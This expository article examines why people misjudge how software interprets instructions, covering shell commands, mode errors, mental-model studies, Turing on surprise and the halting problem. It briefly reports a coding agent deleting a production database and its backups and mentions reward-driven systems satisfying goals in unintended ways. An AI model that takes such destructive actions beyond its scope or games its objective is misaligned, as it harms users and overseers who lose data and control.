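# Whether people can anticipate how software will interpret their instructions

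## What happens between an instruction and its execution

People direct computers with typed commands, programs, formal rules, goals and requests in ordinary language. Software turns each instruction into an action, which often surprises the person who gave the instruction, even when nothing has broken. Psychologists, philosophers, programmers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to explain why. Software can be said to "interpret" an instruction if it has a fixed or learned way of getting from the instruction to an action. A program that compares the letters in file names interprets commands in this sense, even though it doesn't understand what anybody wants.

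"Delete the old backups" is an ordinary instruction. A person with a few years of backups on a disk could give it to at least four kinds of software, and each could delete the wrong files for a different reason.

### One request, four kinds of software

On a command line, a person types a line of text and the computer runs it. Someone trying to delete old files might type `rm *old*`. The `rm` command removes files, and each asterisk stands for any run of characters. According to *glob(7)*, the Linux manual page on such patterns, the system replaces the pattern with a list of matching file names. Because the pattern matches the letters "old" in a file's name rather than the file's age, the command deletes `household-2026.zip` and leaves `backup-2019.zip`.

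Anyone who wants a command to select files by age has to express that age as a number. In GNU's *Deleting Files*, a page of the manual for the file-searching program `find`, the example command uses the condition `-mtime +90`, which selects files last modified more than 90 days ago. But the modification date may not match the age the person has in mind. If someone copied a 2019 backup to a new disk last week, the copy may carry last week's date, in which case the command would skip it.

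Word order also matters. In early 2022 a user complained to the maintainers of `find` about a command of the form `find . -delete -name "*old*"`. The user expected it to delete only the files with matching names, but it deletes everything in the current folder and below. For each file, `find` works through the line from left to right, so it deletes the file before it checks the name. Voelker (2022), in *Docs for find -delete out of sync*, replied that the command line is not a natural language whose parts one can swap at will. In the same thread, Youngman (2022) pointed to the GNU manual's warning against putting `-delete` first, and wrote that he was not sure what to do about the risk beyond documenting it clearly.

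Other tools have modes, which are states that change what the same input does. Suppose a backup program has a test mode, in which `delete old` lists old files, and a live mode, in which the same command removes them. A person who believes the program is still in test mode will delete the files when they meant only to list them. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes a real case. In one experimental text editor, a writer who typed the word "edit" as text while the editor was waiting for commands deleted the whole manuscript and then made the deletion impossible to undo.

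Planning software searches for the best way to reach a given goal. A user might ask for a disk that holds no backup older than 90 days, in as few operations as possible. Erasing the entire disk meets that goal, and so does changing the date on every file to today's. Developers of learning systems often write the goal as a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, and these systems can also satisfy the goal as written in ways the developers didn't intend.

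An agent accepts the request in the person's own words. It combines a language model, a system trained on text that produces replies to written input, with tools for changing files, sending messages or running commands. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for programming agents, in which the model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the turn is complete. The paper calls an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated, as "the old one" does when several candidates fit. If a person asks an agent to delete "the old backups", they could mean everything but the newest copy, or only the copies from a laptop they replaced last year. The agent may settle on either meaning and start deleting.

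Something similar happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which supplies software that car-rental businesses depend on. An agent reportedly working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, deleted the live database and its backups. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The agent later generated an account in which it had guessed instead of verifying, but this is weak evidence of the cause because it is more output from the same language model. The storage arrangements are easier to assess. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that the hosting service allowed a single call to erase a volume and its backups without confirmation.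 Even someone who expected that the agent might delete a volume could have failed to foresee that this would also delete the backups.

### Who makes the choices that the instruction leaves open

A program is a set of instructions in a programming language. Its state is a snapshot of the running computation, including the values it stores and the mode it is in. A specification states what a system must do or achieve, in formal notation or plain language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* places these notions in a hierarchy that Giuseppe Primiero proposed. From top to bottom, its levels are the intention, the specification, the algorithm (the procedure that solves the problem), the human-readable program, the machine code that a processor can run, and the physical execution.

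Each level can be carried out in more than one way at the level below. The intention to free some disk space could lead to many specifications, such as "remove backups older than 90 days". A procedure for that specification could check either the date in the file name or the file's timestamp, and if the two dates disagree, the choice can change which files it deletes. By the time the software acts, somebody or something has made a series of choices that the person's words left open.

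The four kinds of software differ in who makes those choices and when. For `rm` and `find`, programmers made them years ago and wrote them down, so a patient reader can look them up. The makers of a tool with modes also documented their choices, but the manual does not help a user who does not know which mode the tool is in. A planner's choices arise during its search, so its developers can document how the search works and still be unable to list the results. An agent's language model interprets each request as it arrives, using patterns from its training that nobody wrote down as rules.

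Describing that last process as the agent "deciding" what the person wanted may mislead readers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, cautions that the field's vocabulary may anthropomorphise AI systems in misleading ways. This matters for prediction because a person who pictures a human assistant will expect the agent to choose as a human would.

### Intended, expected and executed actions

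The intended action is what the person wants done. The expected action is what the person predicts the machine will do, and the executed action is what the machine does. The interpretation gap is the difference between the expected and executed actions.

Intention and expectation are easy to confuse, because people who type a command normally believe that it will do what they want. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) recounts an example the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe used to separate them. A shopper fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down whatever goes into it. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the shopper changes the basket, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective changes the list. The shopper's list is like an intention, and the detective's is like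 an expectation. Someone who types a command has both. If the command deletes the wrong backups, they want the files back, and they also have a false belief about the software to correct. The interpretation gap concerns what people expect the software to do.

A person can want one result from a command and correctly expect another. For example, somebody may know that a crude command will delete yesterday's backup along with the old ones, but run it anyway because they have no better command. They predicted the unwanted deletion, so there is no gap between what they expected and what the software did.

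A correct prediction doesn't prove that the person understands the software. Someone who thinks `*old*` selects files by age will predict the outcome correctly as long as every old file has "old" in its name and no new file does. That person's mental model, the internal picture people use to predict and explain how a machine works, is wrong from the start, but the error only becomes visible when the pattern selects a new file such as `household.zip`, because "household" contains "old".

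### Slips, wrong predictions, malfunctions and bad ideas

A person who has just lost a file may not know which of several things went wrong. In the cases below, the person wants to remove the files whose names end in `.old`.

| | What the person typed | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | `rm * .old`, with a space the person did not mean to type | The lone asterisk matched every ordinary file in the folder, and `rm` removed them all | In the typing |
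| Wrong prediction | `find . -delete -name "*.old"`, exactly as meant | `find` deleted everything | In the person's belief about the command |
| Malfunction | `rm *.old`, exactly as meant | A fault in the disk damaged other files as well | In the machine |
| Bad idea | `rm *.old`, exactly as meant | The `.old` files went, as predicted, and a month later the person needed one | In the decision to delete them |

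Norman defines a slip as an action that the person did not intend. One way to tell a slip from a wrong prediction is to show the person the line as typed and ask what it will do. Anyone who has used `rm` for a while will notice the stray space and recognize the mistake. The user who complained about `find` could have reread the line many times and still expected it to spare the other files. Only the `find` case shows a failure to foresee what an instruction does, because the `rm` user had in mind a different instruction from the one the machine received.

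Norman counts mode errors as slips in which a person has misclassified the situation. For a study of foresight, however, they are wrong predictions. Norman himself writes that in such cases people form the intention, specify the act and carry it out properly. The writer who typed "edit" meant to press those four keys and did, but was wrong about what they would do in the machine's current state.

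The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following William Duncan, distinguishes malfunctions from bugs. A machine malfunctions when it does not act consistently with its program, and a program contains a bug when it is not correct with respect to its specification. The two look much the same to a user who predicts from the manual, because in both cases the manual was right about what should have happened and the machine did something else. "Malfunction" can therefore cover both. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that there are only hardware problems and programming errors, and that neither is a distinct kind of computational malfunction. That dispute is about what computation is, and a user can sort failures the same way however it is resolved.

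It is harder to say whether an agent that misinterprets an instruction has malfunctioned. Turing (1950) distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine produces a false output although no part has failed. He expected machines that generalize from observed cases to make occasional mistakes. An agent that takes "the old backups" to mean the wrong set of files seems to make an error of conclusion, since every calculation in the language model ran correctly. Whether this is also a malfunction depends on whether a specification defines "old", and often none does. In those cases, the useful comparison is between what the agent did and what the person expected.

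A bad idea involves no gap between what a person expects the software to do and what it does. Norman distinguishes errors in choosing goals and making decisions from slips. *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* uses "mistake" for a departure from an appropriate route towards a goal. That category is wider than bad ideas, since it also includes choosing `find . -delete` through a misunderstanding. Better knowledge of the software would have saved that person's files, but it wouldn't have helped someone who understood `rm *.old` perfectly and should have kept the files.

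Whether a mistake counts as a wrong prediction or a bad idea also depends on how the action is described. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Anscombe with the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally strikes his father. Similarly, a person may correctly predict that a command will remove three files ending in `.old` and have no idea that it will remove the only good copy of the accounts. That person foresaw the action under the first description but not the second. Anyone making a claim about how well people predict software therefore has to decide beforehand which description those people must get right. People will seem better at predicting if they are tested only on file names than if they are tested on consequences.

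### Foresight in principle and in practice

There is a strong case that a person could, in principle, predict what an instruction to a conventional program will cause, given the program, its state, the instruction and unlimited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the computer scientist Donald Knuth for the view that people can predict computational systems with certainty because people made them. It also cites Tony Hoare, an early advocate of mathematical proofs about programs, who admitted that checking a program's correctness is always possible in principle but hardly achievable in practice. Turing attributed his own frequent surprises largely to calculating too little or too hastily. Language models are harder to predict because developers often have them choose among likely words partly at random. The same request can then lead to different actions on different runs, so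 the best possible prediction is a set of probabilities.

The other question is how often people foresee the action with the knowledge and patience they actually have. Argument can't settle this, so it takes a prediction task, in which people say what a machine will do before they see it act. In the message that Voelker answered, the user who complained about `find` proposed sending the line to ten friends and asking them what it would do, without letting them try it. The user was willing to bet that 90 percent would get it wrong.

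## Mental models of machines and how they are tested

The user who bet that ten friends would get the `find` command wrong was making a bet about their mental models. Few people know the manual by heart, so most predict what a command will do from a rough idea of how commands work, based on other commands and perhaps on ordinary sentences.

Norman, in *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), separates a user's mental model of a machine, M(t), from three things that people easily confuse with it: the machine itself, t; the conceptual model, C(t), which is an accurate and complete account of the machine worked out by a designer, teacher or engineer; and a researcher's account of the user's mental model, C(M(t)). In the `find` case, t is the program, and C(t) includes the rule that it works through the line from left to right. M(t) might be "choose the matching files, then delete them".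 But nobody can inspect M(t) directly, so even that description is a C(M(t)), a guess based on what the user wrote.

To predict with a mental model, a person has to "run" it, in Norman's term, by starting from an action and working out in their head what would follow. He concluded that people's ability to do this is severely limited. They also forget the details of machines they haven't used for a while and confuse machines that resemble each other.

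Norman drew these conclusions from watching people use many kinds of device, from digital watches to aircraft. In one study, he had experienced users solve arithmetic problems on three kinds of hand-held calculator. They pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, although only the simplest calculator needed clearing. Some were afraid to press it in the middle of a problem in case it erased too much. One woman wrote down her partial results instead of using the calculator's memory, and told him, "I always take extra steps." Norman thought the extra presses were sensible, because pressing CLEAR repeatedly works on every calculator and users don't have to remember which ones need it. These people doubted their predictions, so they chose actions that would be safe even if the predictions were wrong.

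### Two gulfs between a person and a machine

Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, describes two gulfs that a user has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what the user wants and the action that would achieve it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the machine shows afterwards and knowing whether the user got what they wanted.

Norman's own refrigerator had a freezer compartment, a fresh-food compartment and a labelled control for each, which suggested that each control set one temperature. In use, the controls seemed to affect each other. Norman suspected that one set the only thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. Someone who wanted to make only the freezer colder could not tell from the labels how to set the controls. Because the temperatures took 24 hours to settle, that person might also have forgotten what they had changed by the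 time they could check the result.

The interpretation gap is tied to both gulfs. To choose an action, a person has to predict what each possible action would do, and if they can't see the result, they can't find out that the prediction was wrong. The `rm` command normally prints nothing when it succeeds. Someone who runs `rm *old*` could go for months without noticing that it also deleted `household-2026.zip`, and until then would have no reason to change their mental model.

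A designer can understand a machine perfectly and still leave its users with the wrong idea of how it works. Norman points out that users never see the designer's model. They build their own from the controls, the displays, the error messages and whatever they read of the manual, which he calls the system image. The refrigerator's two separate labels, for example, suggested that it had two thermostats. A bad prediction can therefore be partly the fault of the people who chose the labels.

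### The thermostat as a valve

The best-known study of a wrong mental model is *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986). Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and found two theories of the thermostat. In the feedback theory, the thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when the room is warm enough. In the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, as a tap controls the flow of water.

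The theories predict different results when someone turns the dial far up. Suppose a house is at 55°F and its owner, who wants 68°F, sets the dial to 85°F to get there sooner. If the valve theory were true, the furnace would produce more heat per minute and the house would reach 68°F faster. Under the feedback theory, the furnace has only one speed, so the house reaches 68°F no sooner than it would with the dial set to 68°F. The furnace then keeps heating the house towards 85°F until someone turns the dial down. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right.

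Kempton's clearest example of a valve theorist was Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal. Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats but gave a detailed account of how they work. When he remembered that his parents' furnace used to switch itself on and off at night, he supposed that some heating systems were more sophisticated and kept the valve theory for the rest. Seven months later, he told Kempton that he had forgotten the feedback idea and had probably gone back to using his thermostat as before.

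Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but his evidence was thin. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two gave the whole theory and at least three gave part of it. In a study of 38 homes in rural Wales, 62 percent of the residents questioned said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. Kempton suspected that most people held some mixture of the two theories. In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton later found mental models of thermostats that fitted the feedback theory, but had trouble sorting others into the known types.

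More surprisingly, Kempton claims that the valve theory often leads people to do the right thing. People who hold it turn the heat up in cold weather, which is unnecessary according to a simple feedback theory. In many houses it does help, because some rooms get colder than the one with the thermostat. They also turn the dial up when they come into a cold house. The furnace doesn't work any faster, but the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature, so a person feels better if the air gets warmer than usual for a while. They also correctly expect a lower setting to burn less fuel, although the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat. One woman's husband wrongly concluded from the feedback theory that turning the heat down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would have to warm everything up again in the morning.

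The husband went wrong mainly because he lacked a second theory, about how houses lose heat. Kempton accepts that the feedback theory works well with this addition, but doubts that most people would take the trouble to make it. People who hold the valve theory can quickly answer several everyday questions, but they make some needless adjustments, waste fuel when they forget to turn the dial back down, and are wrong about how fast the house will warm. A test of how well people predict their heating could therefore rank Bill above or below the husband, depending on whether it covered fuel use or warming speed.

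### What happens when people learn how a device works

Kempton had to infer his informants' models from what they told him, but Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, gave people a model and measured its effect. They built a panel of switches, buttons and indicator lights, and asked 40 people to learn how to make one of the lights flash. Half learned only the steps. The other half first studied a diagram and a description that presented the panel as the controls of a "phaser bank", a weapon in *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, either of which could fire the phasers. This group had to pass a quiz on the diagram before going on. Both groups then had the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

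| | Learned how it works, then the steps | Learned the steps only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, over three memory tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after about a week | 79% | 71% |
| Used a short cut where one existed, after about a week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

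Learning the model from the diagram took 19 minutes on average but saved only about 13 minutes of training. The model's clearest benefit was in helping people find shortcuts. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some of the procedures wasteful, and people who knew what the lights meant could see in advance that certain steps would achieve nothing. The model also led some people to conclude wrongly that the device could not work, so they didn't press the firing button. This mistake made up 28 percent of the errors in the group that knew the diagram and 5 percent in the other group.

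In a second experiment, ten new people had to discover the procedures for themselves. The five who had studied the diagram took an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash for the first time, using a method that requires at least 7. Four of the five without the diagram found a method that requires only 5 actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it. Over the first two rounds of tests with malfunctions, 89 percent of the first group's button presses made sense given the other settings, compared with 50 percent of the second group's. Three people in the second group suspected the experimenters of tricking them, but by their last round the group had learned enough through trial and error to perform about as well as the first.

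Kieras (1985), in *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment from Written Instructions*, reports a third experiment that tested whether a *Star Trek* story might help simply because it is fun, by separating the story from the wiring. People needed to know how the controls connected to the parts inside. When the material left that out, the story and its made-up physics didn't help at all. Kieras concluded that knowing how a machine works is useful only if the knowledge is specific enough for a person to work out the exact steps.

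He thought this could explain why earlier researchers had mostly failed to show that such knowledge helps people use text editors. Many software commands are arbitrary. As Kieras notes, nobody could work out from an explanation of computing that the keys "EUN" close a particular editor, because a designer simply picked them. Similarly, a person could understand disks and files thoroughly and still not guess that `-mtime +90` in a `find` command means "last modified more than 90 days ago". People have to remember such rules or look them up.

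### How researchers find out what people expect

The easiest way to measure a mental model is to ask people how well they understand the machine, but people tend to overestimate their understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested this. Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them and rated their understanding again, and the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms like these than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

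The illusion may arise because people mistake being able to use a thing for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio works. The illusion is therefore weaker evidence about prediction than it seems, since a person who can't explain how a zipper works still knows what will happen when they pull it.

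Interviews get closer to a person's mental model, but the questions can change the answers. Bill said that Kempton's questioning had forced the feedback theory on him. Interviews can also miss what people know. When Kieras asked people to describe electronic devices in front of them, even experts tended not to mention what went on inside. In a follow-up, ordinary students said considerably more about the insides because he asked about them directly. Asking people to draw a device, such as a thermostat, makes them commit to some arrangement of its parts, but a correct drawing doesn't show that they can work out what those parts will do next.

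People's behavior does not reliably show which theory they hold, even when it is recorded automatically. Kempton had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 houses in New Jersey, and in one house somebody changed the dial at least once an hour whenever the household was likely to be awake. This pattern fits the valve theory, but Kempton had not interviewed the family and admits that they could have been arguing about the temperature. Bill believed that turning the dial far up would warm the house faster, but he sometimes held back because it felt sinful, and then he behaved exactly like someone with the feedback theory.

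A prediction task avoids much of this because it measures the interpretation gap directly. With an interview or a drawing, a researcher has to work out what the person's model implies and then assume that the person would have worked it out too. Norman's calculator users are a good reason to doubt that assumption. The Welsh study's question about turning the thermostat up full was a simple prediction task, and it separated the two theories because each implies a different answer.

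Prediction tasks have weaknesses too. They don't reveal why a person gave an answer, so researchers may still need to interview people. Answers might also depend on what people have just been thinking about. In an unpublished study that Kempton cites, 43 college students said what they would do to heat a cold house as quickly as possible. The share who would turn the thermostat above the temperature they wanted ranged from 24 to 46 percent, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about beforehand. The students were choosing an action rather than making a prediction, but the result suggests that some people don't have one fixed mental model.

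### How people picture chatbots

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults about AI. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses their public data. Asked what a chatbot does when it answers a question, 45 percent of respondents said that it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent that it follows a script of prewritten replies, and 6 percent that a human writes each answer. Only 28 percent picked the answer that the surveyors counted as correct, that the chatbot guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Among regular users, 27 percent picked it.

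Someone who pictures a database would probably expect the same question to get the same answer every time, and a question with no stored answer to get none. Both expectations can be wrong for a language model. But the survey asked people to choose between descriptions of a mechanism, not to predict a particular reply, so the 28 percent who chose correctly may not predict much better than the rest. Much like Ohm's law for a radio, "it guesses the next word" is true of a language model but too general to help by Kieras's standard, because nobody can work out from it what a chatbot will do when asked to delete the old backups.

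The survey also found that 51 percent of respondents knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate", or make things up. The blog post concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can do this. That overstates the result, because someone who doesn't know this use of the word may still expect a chatbot to get things wrong.

*Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* (Hoefer, 2025) gives some reasons why experience may not correct people's ideas about AI systems. Similar requests can produce different results, which makes patterns hard to spot. A company can also replace a product's language model without changing the interface, so a user's mental model from last year describes software that no longer exists.

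Hoefer watched 18 people use different versions of a calendar, including ones that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. These versions could generally handle long, rambling stories with events out of order. Some people still gave them one short statement at a time, because they expected little after using Apple's assistant Siri or Zoom's automatic transcripts. One participant felt a need to "speak like a computer". The computer science students were the most cautious. Like the extra presses of CLEAR, their caution helped them avoid a bad surprise, but it also kept them from finding out that their model was wrong and that longer statements would have worked too. Some of the others became less cautious, and a few tested the calendar's limits by giving it bogus commands.

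### Whether people need a model at all

Most people can make a phone call without knowing how the network connects it. Kieras and Bovair raise this example themselves, and it supports the reasonable objection that people may operate machines mainly by habit, in which case their mental models matter much less than psychologists suppose. Norman partly agrees. He thinks expert users can usually do without a conceptual model, but that it becomes essential when people are learning or something has gone wrong.

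Kieras, however, has some evidence that people reason about what a device needs instead of following a habit. He asked electronics experts and ordinary students to operate devices ranging from a portable radio to a laboratory stimulator, and looked at the cases in which people succeeded without reading the detailed instructions. If they had been following a habit, they should have performed much the same steps in much the same order. Everybody plugged the radio in first, but there was little common pattern after that. People worked out what had to be true for the device to do its job and adjusted the controls until it was. Kieras limits this finding to equipment that people know in a general way, since someone with intensive training on one machine may well follow a fixed routine.

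Even habitual actions come with expectations. A person who dials a familiar number expects a particular phone to ring because it did on earlier calls, and this expectation is good enough as long as the next call is like them. On a less familiar machine, the same confidence can waste a lot of time. Many of Kieras's experts tried to set up the stimulator from the main task statement alone, plugged a lamp into the wrong connector, and then spent a long time trying to make it work.

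People can also act out of habit even when they have a correct model. In one of Kieras and Bovair's malfunctions, the light for the main accumulator was on but the phasers didn't fire. Anyone who followed the diagram could conclude that the phasers themselves were broken and that switching to the other accumulator was therefore pointless. But most people had by then learned a simpler rule of trying the other accumulator whenever the first one failed. Ninety percent of those who had never seen the diagram followed this rule, and so did 80 percent of those who had studied the diagram and passed the quiz.

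## Why knowing the rules does not reveal their consequences

When the phasers failed, most of the people who had studied Kieras and Bovair's diagram had the right mental model but didn't work out what followed from it. According to an old argument about computers, this shouldn't happen to the people who write a machine's instructions.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

The argument starts from a remark by Ada Lovelace, who in the 1840s wrote a long set of notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. The engine, she wrote, "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." A century later, Turing discussed a variant of her remark, that a machine can never take people by surprise. The variant needs three premises:

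1. A machine does only what people have instructed it to do, a premise close to one that Arthur Samuel later used against Norbert Wiener's warnings about machines.
2. The people who gave the instructions know what those instructions are.
3. Anyone who knows a set of instructions also knows everything that follows from them.

If all three were true, a machine couldn't surprise the people who instructed it. Turing attacked the third, the assumption that all the consequences of a fact come to mind together with the fact. He called it a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mainly because he had calculated too little or too carelessly. So a person can know the facts without knowing their consequences, and working out the consequences is worth the trouble.

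Turing's example is ambiguous. He imagines assuming that the voltage at one point in a machine is the same as at another. If he is wrong, he may have failed to calculate a consequence, but he may also have been mistaken about the equipment. A defender of the third premise could therefore reply that he didn't know the facts.

Lovelace doesn't seem to have believed the third premise. She pointed out in the same notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out before. One of her examples was the motion of the moon, for which astronomers had calculated about 295 quantities and agreed exactly on only 101. Her remark limits the engine to procedures that people know how to order, but they can know how to order a calculation without knowing its result.

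### A rule with no hidden facts

A better test of the third premise is a rule so simple that nobody could misread it or lack a relevant fact. Take a whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add one. Repeat this with each result until you reach 1. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

| Starting number | Steps to reach 1 | Highest number on the way |
|---|---|---|
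| 26 | 10 | 40 |
| 27 | 111 | 9,232 |
| 28 | 18 | 52 |

A ten-year-old could carry out any one of the 111 steps that take 27 to 1 under the Collatz rule. But nobody can tell by looking at the rule that the sequence will climb to 9,232, or that 27 will behave so differently from the numbers next to it.

People can work out some of the rule's effects without running it. Tripling an odd number and adding one always gives an even number, so at least one halving follows. About half the time the result can be halved again, about a quarter of the time a third halving follows, and so on, which makes two halvings per tripling on average. One tripling and two halvings multiply a number by roughly three quarters, so the numbers should tend to shrink. This prediction is sensible and works well for 26 and 28. But the path from 27 has only 70 halvings for its 41 triplings, and the numbers climb for a long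 time before they come down.

Whether every starting number eventually reaches 1 is a famous unsolved problem called the Collatz conjecture. In late November 2026, *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) still presented it as easy to state and hard to prove. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents and mathematicians share machine-checked mathematics, credits Lech Mazur with a partial result from September 2026. He proved that at least a fixed share of starting numbers reach 1 within a number of steps equal to 10.46 times the natural logarithm of the starting number. For numbers around 27, the limit is about 34 steps, so 26 and 28 qualify but 27 doesn't.

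Anyone can show that 27 reaches 1 by applying the rule until it does. This method would fail for a number whose path climbed forever, because a computer applying the rule would keep going and nobody watching could tell whether the numbers were about to come down.

### No general test for whether a program stops

The halting problem is the task of predicting whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve it in general, a result that goes back to Turing's work in 1936.

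Suppose someone has written such a program and called it HALTS. It takes the text of a program and an input for that program. It always finishes, and it correctly prints "stops" or "never stops". The text of a program can itself be an input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. With HALTS available, anyone could write another program, CONTRARY, which takes the text of some program, `p`:

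```
CONTRARY(p):
    run HALTS on the program p, with p as its input
    if HALTS prints "stops", loop forever
    if HALTS prints "never stops", stop
```

We can now run CONTRARY on its own text. If HALTS prints "stops", CONTRARY loops forever. If HALTS prints "never stops", CONTRARY stops. HALTS is wrong in both cases, but it was supposed to be right about every program, so no such program can exist. The proof assumes nothing about how HALTS works, so a cleverer method or a faster computer wouldn't help.

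In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result from whether a program stops to almost every other question about its behavior. He proved that if the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

For example, there is no perfect test for whether a program will ever delete `household.zip`. Someone could take any program that leaves the file alone and add a last line that deletes it. The new program deletes the file only if the original part stops, so a perfect test for deletion would also be a perfect test for stopping, which is impossible.

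These results limit what a person could predict about a conventional program, even with unlimited time. The person could work out what the program does at its thousandth step or its billionth. But if the program hasn't deleted the file yet, just working through more steps may never show whether it will.

The proof strictly applies only to computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so if it runs long enough without new input, it must either stop or repeat a state. A checker could in principle watch for the repeat, but this is little help in practice because even 1,000 bits of memory have more than 10<sup>300</sup> possible states. Turing had a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its reply to a number they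 hadn't tried. People who use software without seeing its code are in much the same position, since they too must predict its behavior from its past responses.

These theorems concern methods that must give the right answer for every program, so they don't settle how many particular programs people can predict. A checker that sometimes prints "don't know" avoids the contradiction and can still be very useful. The theorems also don't explain why the user in the first section misjudged `find . -delete -name "*old*"`. That command works through a limited number of files and then stops, and anyone who knew that `find` evaluates its conditions and actions from left to right could have predicted the result in a few seconds.

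### How much a person can keep in mind

Limits on memory and attention usually stop people from working out the consequences of rules long before any limit of logic does. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can consider together. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In one problem, people preferred fresh cakes to frozen ones, but the strength of this preference depended on whether the cakes were chocolate or carrot.

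The participants, 30 academics who had experience with this kind of data, looked at bar graphs and completed a written description to match. They were significantly slower and less accurate on problems with four interacting variables than on problems with three. With five, they did no better than chance. Participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" about the four-variable problems, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005).

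A backup program could easily have four interacting conditions. Suppose it deletes files over a certain age, but only in live mode, and it spares files the user has pinned unless the disk is nearly full. A user might understand each of these settings and still be unable to say how changing one would affect a particular set of files. Halford warned that people under this sort of load may simplify the task by leaving something out.

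Halford's team deliberately chose problems that people couldn't easily break into parts, but most software is easier to break up. *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways people get around the limit. They can deal with one part of a task at a time or combine several variables into one. Speed, for instance, relates distance to time, but a driver can read it as the position of a single pointer. However, the pointer doesn't show how the speed would change if the same trip took longer. Similarly, the word "old" in "delete the old backups" combines a date, a cut-off and a choice of which date to use, and someone who thinks only of "old files" may forget that the software needs all three.

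Following a program line by line puts a different load on memory. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, recruited people online who could read simple Python programs. In one experiment, 15 people saw ten variables with their values, such as `x = 4`, for two seconds each. They remembered about seven on average. Naming the variables with ordinary nouns instead of single letters made no significant difference.

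In the next experiment, people had to calculate as well. They saw one line at a time, typed its value and couldn't look back. A program might begin like this:

```
a = 4 + 3
k = a - 2
p = k + a
m = p - k
```

The correct values are 7, 5, 12 and 7. Someone who reaches the last line and mistakes the value of `a` for that of `k` will get 5 instead. The programs had 11 lines, and on average people made their first mistake around line 8. Of the 101 mistakes, 53 matched the result of swapping two variables, and these tended to come later in the program than the other mistakes. Some of the 53 may have been arithmetic errors that happened to give the same number, which becomes more likely as the number of variables grows. Still, people often seem to have remembered the values but forgotten which variable each one belonged to.

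People do better when they can see the whole program, and the experiments banned pen and paper. Programmers also recognize familiar patterns in real code, which they couldn't do here. On the other hand, the test programs were much simpler than real ones, with nothing harder than adding and subtracting small numbers, and no variable changed its value. Crichton and colleagues point out that variables in real programs often do change, which might cause further confusion. The figure of seven variables is therefore a poor guide to how large a program somebody can understand, but it does suggest why people lose track of even very short programs when they try to run them in their heads.

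The path from 27 is hard to follow because it is long. A person who gets each step right 99 times out of 100 has only about a one in three chance of completing all 111 steps without a mistake, even though there is only one number to remember at a time.

### Misjudging what builds up

People can also get the consequences wrong when they have hardly anything to remember or calculate. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave 173 graduate students a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All had taken calculus. Nearly all could say when the most people entered (96 percent) and left (95 percent). Only 44 percent could say when the most people were in the store, and 31 percent when the fewest were.

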